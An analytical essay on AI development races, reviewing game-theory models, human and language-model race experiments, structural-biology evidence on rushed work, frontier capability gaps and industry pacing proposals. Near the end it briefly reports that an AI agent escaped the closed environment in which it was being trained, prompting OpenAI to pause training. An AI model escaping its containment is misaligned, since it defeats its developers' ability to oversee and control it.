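Real firms do not all compete with one another equally. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places up to about 1,000 developers on networks where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, but unsafe play becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone of short races when a few hubs have many links and most developers have few. Unsafe play falls further if a developer's rivals also tend to compete with one another.

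The running example suggests why. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60 percent and a hub has 20 rivals. The hub earns 20 × 52 = 1,040 per round if it and all its rivals are safe, but only 620 if it is unsafe and they copy it. A small developer with two rivals can earn at most 122 by being unsafe, and a safe hub earns more than that even if only three of its 20 rivals are safe. Small developers therefore tend to copy safe hubs.

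This works only because hubs add up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit almost disappears.

In the model's short races, making a few of the best-connected developers permanently safe greatly reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone and has a smaller effect in the innovation zone. In long races, making only the best-connected developer permanently safe is usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the developers would be jointly better off taking risks.

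Developers in this model are unequal in how many rivals they have, not in capability. A few leading AI developers who all compete with one another form a network without hubs, so the result applies better to the many firms that build products for different markets.

### Imitation among a handful of firms

Imitation need not mean that one company deliberately copies another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that selection among AI systems can also happen when users adopt or abandon them, or when developers replace them. Similarly, careless firms could grow because customers and investors move to them, even if there are only a few firms and none changes its strategy. Customers can see that a product came out sooner more easily than that its developer took a greater risk.

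If imitation does mean copying, population size matters a great deal. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) also models the race in a population of 100 development teams. In a population that large, safe teams can prosper in races against each other, and other teams can see their success. When the whole population is in a single race, a safe team can only compare itself with the rival that beat it.

Suppose there are only two teams and the risk of disaster is 90 percent, well inside the compliance zone. If only one is unsafe, it earns 15 per round on average and its safe rival earns 2. With β = 0.1, the safe team copies the unsafe one 79 percent of the time when it compares their earnings. Each team then earns 8, compared with 52 if both were safe. Neither can return to safety by copying, because no safe team is left. The unsafe team earns more than its safe rival unless the risk is above about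 99 percent.

Firms also see individual results, whereas the teams in these models compare long-run averages. If unsafe work carries a 10 percent risk of disaster in each race, there is a 59 percent chance that five races in a row will pass without one, and carelessness will then look like the better strategy. Imitators cannot learn from a catastrophe that ends the contest for everyone.

However, a few large firms can anticipate how their rivals will respond, which imitators cannot do. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to match any acceleration. A conditionally safe team reacts only to what a rival has already done. Evolutionary models may therefore exaggerate how readily unsafe play spreads among firms that watch each other closely.

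Even people in a simple game may copy success only loosely. The evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits the players' choices best when imitation depends only weakly on success and random changes of strategy are fairly common.

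## Do people and firms behave as the models predict?

In a laboratory contest, economists can set the prize, the costs and the number of rivals, then compare what people do with what a model predicts. Real contests are harder to compare with a model because few leave a record of how careful the contenders were.

### Wars of attrition with real players

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had 282 people at the University of Mannheim compete in pairs for a prize of 100. Most of them played a war of attrition with a running clock. Players knew their own cost per second but only the range from which the computer had drawn their rival's. When costs range from 2.2 to 4.4 a second, a player with a cost of 3.3 gives up after 18 seconds in equilibrium, and one with a cost of 2.4 gives up after 81.

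Players with higher costs gave up sooner, as the theory predicts. But on average, players were willing to stay only about 82 percent as long as in equilibrium, and the fights cost them 21 percent less than predicted.

A group of 36 players who met a new rival every round gave up just as early as players who kept meeting the same one, so an unspoken understanding between repeat rivals to fight less probably does not explain the early exits. Play also did not move towards the equilibrium over the 24 rounds. Dislike of risk could explain part of the shortfall, since Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that risk-averse players hold out for less time.

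Watching costs mount may also affect when players quit. When players had to name a quitting time in advance, they fell only 8 percent short, which could be chance. With two players, naming a time in advance is strategically equivalent to deciding as the clock runs, so standard theory predicts no difference, and the experiment is too small to be sure there was one. A developer that reviews its losses every quarter is more like the players who watched the clock.

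People may fight for longer than models predict when they know one another's strength. Hörisch and Kirchkamp describe an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three players, knowing one another's costs, each waited for someone else to volunteer for a costly task. In the only equilibrium that is sensible at every stage of the game, someone volunteers at once, but the players held out for much longer. This counts against models of instant exit, such as Ghemawat and Nalebuff's, which rely on contenders foreseeing how a long fight would end.

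### More bidders, more overspending

In equilibrium, equal contenders in an all-pay auction with public values together spend the whole value of the prize on average, however many there are. Most experiments find that people spend more than the equilibrium amount. Among the earlier studies Hörisch and Kirchkamp list, players overspent in four of five on all-pay auctions and seven of ten on lottery contests like Tullock's. Only one lottery study found that players spent less than the equilibrium amount.

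Overspending in the auctions seems to depend on the number of bidders. The four studies that found overspending had between four and twelve bidders in each contest. One of them, by Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), used groups of 4, 8 and 12. The study by Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), which found no overspending, had two bidders. In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's own two-player auction, people bid 13 percent above the equilibrium, but the difference could be due to chance.

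Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998) predict this pattern with a model of bidders who are not fully rational. One reason to expect it is that bidders have more room to bid too much than too little. With ten equal bidders and a prize of 100, half of all bids should be below about 0.2, and nobody can bid less than zero. The five studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. If the pattern holds for AI developers, though, extra labs would raise total spending even in a contest where the theory predicts no change.

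The overspending may also come from the strongest contenders. In four-player auctions with private costs, Müller and Schotter (2007) found that players with high costs bid less than in equilibrium and players with low costs bid more. If danger depends on the most advanced lab, this pattern is more dangerous than the same overspending spread evenly across labs.

### Faster and poorer work in structural biology

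The closest measured case of competitors trading quality for speed comes from structural biology. Researchers work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by passing X-rays through a crystal of it and fitting a model to the results. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. These scores measure the quality of a team's work separately from the protein's importance.

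*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the archive to test a model in which two scientists, who cannot see each other's progress, each decide how long to let a project mature. As in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent model, waiting improves the work but raises the risk of coming second. Hill and Stein's model predicts that important projects attract more competition, so scientists rush them and do them less well.

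The sample contains 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had solved for the first time. Nobody can observe how much competition a scientist feared, so Hill and Stein used each structure's predicted citations as a stand-in. They based the predictions only on facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared a protein at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with one at the 10th.

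The more important protein had about a 10 percent chance of being the subject of a late-stage race between teams, compared with 6 percent for the less important one. University and company scientists finished their work on the more important protein about two and a half months sooner, where a typical project took 22 months, and the quality of that work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, but allowing for their size and complexity reduces the quality gap by only about a tenth. As a stronger check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded consortia that try to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race to be first. Their structures of important proteins were also of lower quality than their others, but the gap was much smaller, and they spent slightly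 longer on the important ones. Subtracting these differences from those found among other scientists gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of competition.

A third estimate compares human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins are no more complex, but they are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race because they have more medical uses.

| Comparison | Working time | Quality, in standard deviations |
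|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins, university and company scientists | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, minus the difference found in public consortia | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Human and other proteins | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

If quality follows a normal distribution, a fall of 0.4 standard deviations moves a structure from the 50th percentile to about the 34th.

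Work by the same senior scientist was about 0.5 standard deviations worse on important proteins than on unimportant ones, so the effect does not arise only because careless scientists choose important topics. The difference in working time was no longer clear in this comparison.

One result fits less well. Hill and Stein found that proteins that had actually been in a race took about five months less than those that had not, but were of almost exactly the same quality. They argue that whether a race happened is a poor measure of whether a scientist feared one, since rivals work in secret. That is plausible, but the evidence on quality then rests on indirect comparisons.

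A survey experiment supports their interpretation. Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields about an imaginary project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Researchers who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers show what they expect to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

Later teams usually corrected poor structures by solving the same protein again. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, and say it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Until a poor structure is corrected, it can also hold up other work. About 35 percent of the university and company structures were not detailed enough for designing drugs.

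The rewards in this field are far from winner-take-all. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) finds that the losing team receives 21 percent fewer citations. If citations were all that mattered and a failed project earned none, this would be an enmity of 0.21 on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's scale. Even this mild penalty seems to be enough to make scientists hurry.

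The study measures competition by whether a scientist faces any rival, so it cannot show what effect a third or a tenth team would have.

### An AI race for £2

The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, risked losing everything they had earned, whereas structural biologists who cut corners do not risk a disaster. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the game. The participants played in pairs, each taking the role of a company.

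In every round, each player chose a safe move or a faster, unsafe one. If both played safe, they earned 1 each, and if both played unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The prize of 100 was worth £2, and players who tied split it. The winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent if all of them were.

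Suppose each player must be either always safe or always unsafe, and the race lasts the average nine rounds. If p is the maximum risk, the expected payoffs are:

- **Both safe:** 50 + 9 = 59 each
- **Both unsafe:** 68(1 − p) each
- **One unsafe:** 121.6(1 − p) for the unsafe player and 5.4 for the safe one

A player with a safe rival should also be safe if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − p), which holds when the risk p is at least 51.5 percent. A player with an unsafe rival should also be unsafe if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which holds when p is at most 92.1 percent. Between these thresholds, including at risks of 60 and 90 percent, the players face a coordination game in which both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria.

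The thresholds change if players can respond to each other. If a rival is always safe, a single unsafe move gives a player a half-step lead. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, making one unsafe move out of nine carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. It raises the player's average earnings from 59 to 99, so always being safe is no longer an equilibrium.

The experimenters therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. With these included, the equilibrium is to play unsafe at 10 and 60 percent, and to start safe and then copy at 90 percent. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 without facing any setback. A player who was unsafe from the start would earn 6.8.

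The table compares the players' choices after the first round with predictions from *Humans Are More Diverse*, which uses an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread quickly.

| Maximum risk | Payoff if both are always safe | Payoff if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 98% | 56% |
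| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 2% | 56% |

People responded to the risk far less than the model predicts. The experimenters preregistered the hypothesis that people would be safer when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the results did not support it. They also expected people who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task to make more unsafe moves in the race, but those people did not. Unsafe moves were more common in a 10 percent version that the experimenters added later, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

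The rival's most recent move mattered more. The odds that a player would make an unsafe move were more than twice as high after the rival had made one. This resembles the conditional safety in Han and colleagues' models.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe move, but only when both players had just been safe. The p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and rose to 0.113 without players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, which assumed that a lead had the same effect regardless of the previous moves, leaders were slightly more likely to be unsafe. The experimenters had not planned these tests in advance and warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

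The game also gave laggards an unusually strong reason to be unsafe. Unsafe moves paid more in every round, and only a winner could suffer the setback, so a player who was certain to lose gained nothing by playing safe. A real laggard might be more cautious if its own accident could ruin it. Still, the experimenters cite earlier tournament studies in which people took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

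These findings are compatible with the laboratory patent race in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, in which followers invested least. Catching up in the patent race required extra effort, whereas the faster move in the AI race also gave a higher immediate payoff. Whether a laggard gives up or gambles may therefore depend on which requires less sacrifice.

### Language models and larger fields

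*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, put language models in the same race. The researchers recorded 60 two-player performances from each of seven models and compared them with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves was 56 percent for people, 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

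The AI models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe move almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, as the evolutionary model predicts for those two cases. GPT-5-nano hardly responded to risk. People's choices varied more than those of any single AI model. In a separate set of races, telling the AI models to act as a risk-taking executive rather than a cautious one raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results of a simulated race therefore depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

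The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models. In theory, safety is harder to sustain in this game when there are more companies, as in Han and colleagues' short races. The second column of the table, calculated as before but with the payoff formulas for larger groups, gives the maximum risk above which no company would switch from always safe to always unsafe if all its rivals were safe. With three or more companies, everyone being unsafe is also an equilibrium at any risk, because a lone safe company earns nothing or loses money.

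| Companies | Risk needed to keep all companies safe | Unsafe moves, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves, GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 14% | 55% |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as the field grew from three companies to five. The largest change was GPT-5.4-nano's jump between two companies and three, in the direction the theory predicts. But the two-company figures come from a separate set of races that the researchers did not match to the others. A larger group also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the prompt, so the researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of group size. They ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

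The larger races also show why the effect of position is hard to study. With no instruction about its character, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent of the time when it was last. When the prompt described a risk-taker, the order reversed, with 63 percent when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. The researchers suggest that the order reversed because unsafe moves carry a player into the lead, so the leaders tend to be players who were already taking risks. The same problem affects the human experiment.

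Some of the models may not have understood the race. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its results show that a language model can make plausible moves in a game without reliably working out what those moves lead to. This model was not one of the seven compared with people, so the others may have understood more.

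### From small games to laboratories and states

The AI race experiment with human players had relative payoffs like those of a dangerous contest. A safe player who lost to an unsafe one earned 5.4, while a winner could earn about 120, or nothing after a setback. That is an enmity of about 0.96 on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's scale. But the prize was only £2, and nobody feared what a rival would do with it. A government that believes its survival is at stake could be either more careful or more desperate than these players.

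Risk aversion also matters more when the stakes are larger. Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculate that it shortens wars of attrition, so a company whose survival was at stake might give up even sooner than the players in Mannheim. But executives often risk other people's money, which could make them more willing to keep fighting.

None of these experiments includes a disaster that harms every contender. A setback in the AI race experiment hurt only the winner, and a poor protein structure mostly inconvenienced later researchers. The experiments therefore cannot test what Gan's model or Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts about shared catastrophe, where the effect of extra firms is most disputed. An experiment could easily add such a disaster by wiping out the whole group's earnings whenever one player's gamble failed, and could also vary the size of the group.

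Organisations also decide differently from individuals. An AI company has analysts who can work out a rival's best reply, it meets the same few rivals for years, and it can talk to them. These advantages should bring its behaviour closer to equilibrium, or help it reach a better equilibrium than strangers would. But a company makes its largest investments only a few times, and players in Mannheim got no closer to equilibrium even after 24 attempts.

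Hill and Stein's scientists are a better guide here because they are professionals who work for months or years with their careers at stake. Their behaviour supports the assumption, common to most AI race models, that a contender who fears a rival will give up some quality for speed. It does not show how much safety an AI developer would give up. A developer should be more careful than a scientist, because rushing might harm the developer itself, whereas a scientist who rushes gets a slightly worse paper.

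The players' reactions to each other may carry over to AI developers better than the exact rates of unsafe play. In the AI race experiment with human players, raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent reduced unsafe moves by only 8 percentage points, while players responded strongly to what a rival had just done. If developers behave similarly, warnings about danger would slow a race less than seeing a competitor show restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium relies on firms matching each other in this way. But firms that match each other also copy unsafe behavior, and a developer with more rivals is more likely to see at least one of them acting unsafely.

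## How many AI developers are at the frontier, how close and how hostile?

The number of contenders in an AI race depends on how far behind a developer can be and still affect the leaders. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability, which is one way to measure that distance.

According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point lead was equal to about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

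### Two contenders, four or nine

Epoch AI also publishes dated scores for individual models. The table lists the best model that each of nine developers had released by mid-June 2026. The fourth column converts each model's distance from the top score into months, at 14 points a year. The last column gives the time between the model's release and the first release of an equal or higher-scoring model by another developer.

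| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind the top score | Months after another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | First |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | Less than 1 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 | Less than 1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 | 7 |
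| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 | 9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 | 8 |

Of the nine developers, two were within a month of the top, four were within six months, and all were within a year. Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are Chinese. Z.ai had the best open-weights model, which anyone can download, and it was about seven months behind the top.

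The number of developers that matter depends on the model of the race, so the same industry can count as two racers or nine. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public capabilities, only the gap between the top two normally matters. In Gan's model, every lab that adds hazard matters, including one seven months behind, because it may build systems as dangerous as today's best in about seven months.

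Google's row shows how much a gap depends on timing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks after the first models to reach its score, but by June Google was five months behind because it had not yet released a stronger model. A developer seems to fall behind between releases and gain ground when it releases a new model.

A second index, from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, shows a wider spread. Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, although Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. The two indexes use different scales, so the 21-point gap cannot be converted into months at Epoch's rate.

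### How far to trust a gap in months

Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, or about ten months of progress. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, so it matters less when comparing them. The scores also change as Epoch updates the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below the figure in the November newsletter.

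The number of months that a gap in points represents also depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. Between April and November 2026 the best score rose from 161 to 174, or about 24 points a year if the scale stayed the same. At that pace, a 5-point gap equals two and a half months instead of four.

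A single index score also leaves out differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Developers that lead in different fields may be competing for different prizes. Models that tie on the index can also perform differently in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average score was 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2's.

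Leads are short by any of these measures. GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Google had the top score in November 2025, OpenAI in April 2026 and Anthropic in November 2026. These short leads and changes of leader are evidence against epsilon-preemption, in which the laggard drops out as soon as it falls slightly behind, and against racing models in which leads tend to grow. They fit better with Fudenberg and colleagues' models, in which a laggard can overtake the leader.

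Frequent changes of leader are also a problem for models in which a team chooses its level of safety only once. Suppose that dropping every precaution would gain a developer three months, and that enmity is 0.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a leader four months ahead can be fully careful, while one level with its rival takes no precautions. Judged by released models, Anthropic went from four months ahead to level in about a week. No company could rebuild its safety programme that quickly, so the gap it expects over the next year probably matters more than the gap today.

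### Models that have not been released

Epoch can score only the models it can test. Its data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, an unreleased system, without a score.

A public score shows only that a developer had reached at least that level by the release date. If two developers are level on released models, but the first has in-house systems two months ahead of its public ones and the second has in-house systems six months ahead, the second is really four months ahead. If the first developer seemed three months ahead in public, it would really be one month behind.

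Information about rivals' progress is therefore partly public and partly private. Developers know roughly how advanced their rivals were a few months ago but not how advanced they are now, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' race with delayed observation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers cannot sustain pacing if this delay is long enough.

### The cost of staying in

Spending is easier to measure. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), in Fortune, lists planned 2026 capital spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has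 now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

These figures can give a rough length for a war of attrition. Suppose two equal firms each spend $200 billion a year to stay in, and the survivor's prize is worth $2 trillion. Each must leave at a rate of 10 percent a year to keep the other willing to fight, and the fight lasts five years on average. But the data centres also serve cloud customers and other businesses. If only a quarter of the spending went on staying at the frontier, the fight would last 20 years on average. The accounts show what a company spends but not how much it would save by giving up frontier development.

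A company that left the race would still owe its long-term commitments, which reduces that saving. The $3 trillion in The Next Web's headline covers five companies and includes leases of up to 30 years.

Developers also differ in how they are funded. Alphabet and Meta have large advertising businesses. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

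Investors have since become more nervous. The Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. In the simplest war of attrition, a contender whose rivals know when its money will run out should leave at once. A developer that depends on investors can also run out of money, but nobody knows exactly when it would, which may be why a fall in share prices need not lead to a quick exit.

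### What a rival's win would mean

Enmity is the hardest to measure because it depends on what a contender expects to happen if it loses. Public statements give some idea of its direction. In its November statement on human control, OpenAI says that commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice, but countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. This suggests less enmity between companies than between states. Basu writes that President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

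Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their hostility towards rivals. They can cite fear of a foreign rival to argue against regulation, while praising competition may help them fend off accusations of monopoly. A company's valuation doesn't show how hostile it is either, because it combines what the company would be worth if it won with what it would be worth in second place.

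The gaps between developers may matter more than their level of enmity. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's safety can be no higher than a rival's distance behind divided by that rival's enmity. A rival seven months behind, with an enmity of 1, would therefore have no effect unless dropping every precaution gained it more than seven months. If full precautions take three months, an American rival one month behind (a third of that time), with an enmity of only 0.5, would limit the leader's safety to 0.67. On the June figures, the close rival therefore limits the leader's safety more than the hostile one does, though secret progress or fast copying could reverse that.

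### Proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon said they supported this. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits.

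If these leaders meant what they said, their companies are in the range where both prefer pacing to racing, and the obstacle is a lack of trust. The statements are weak evidence of that preference, because a company that planned to keep racing would also gain if its rivals slowed down.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the first joint document after Amodei's call. It did not limit the speed of AI development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe its commitments as voluntary and note that "super intelligence" here means AI. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding",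 and Amodei only "a start".

Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and finds that, in his model, it would not slow the race. It could still help indirectly if rivals learned what the outside evaluators found. No Chinese developer signed, so four of the nine developers in the table are outside the accord.

In August the White House met leading AI companies about a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller American developers were unhappy with the secrecy. Rules that only the largest companies can see could discourage entry, whether or not they improve safety.

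In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, acting on its own, after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost". Game-theoretic models predict such a cost for a lab that slows down alone, but the only evidence of it here is OpenAI's own statement.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This arrangement resembles the rising safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,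 or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it a week earlier and published the company's scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Labs in Gan's model likewise respond to a safety requirement by doing more capability research.

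If developers published scores for models they had not released, even an imperfect measure could make hidden progress easier to see. Rivals would also need a way to check the scores, because a lab that was secretly racing would have an incentive to understate its pace.

### When a rival drops its safeguards

Some developers' safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, say how the developer may respond to careless rivals. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024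 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Later versions of these frameworks may have different terms.

Clauses like these resemble the conditional safety in Han and colleagues' models, in which a team starts out safe but becomes unsafe once a rival has been. If every developer had OpenAI's clause and began with strong safeguards, none could be the first to lower them. One developer without the clause would be enough to release all the others. If each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of lacking safeguards, the chance that at least one lacks them is 10 percent with one rival and 57 percent with eight.

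Anthropic's reason for the exception holds in Polborn's model, where only the most reckless firm affects the risk, so caution by any other firm doesn't reduce it. It fails in the version of Gan's model where each lab adds its own risk, because a second careless lab then adds as much danger as the first.
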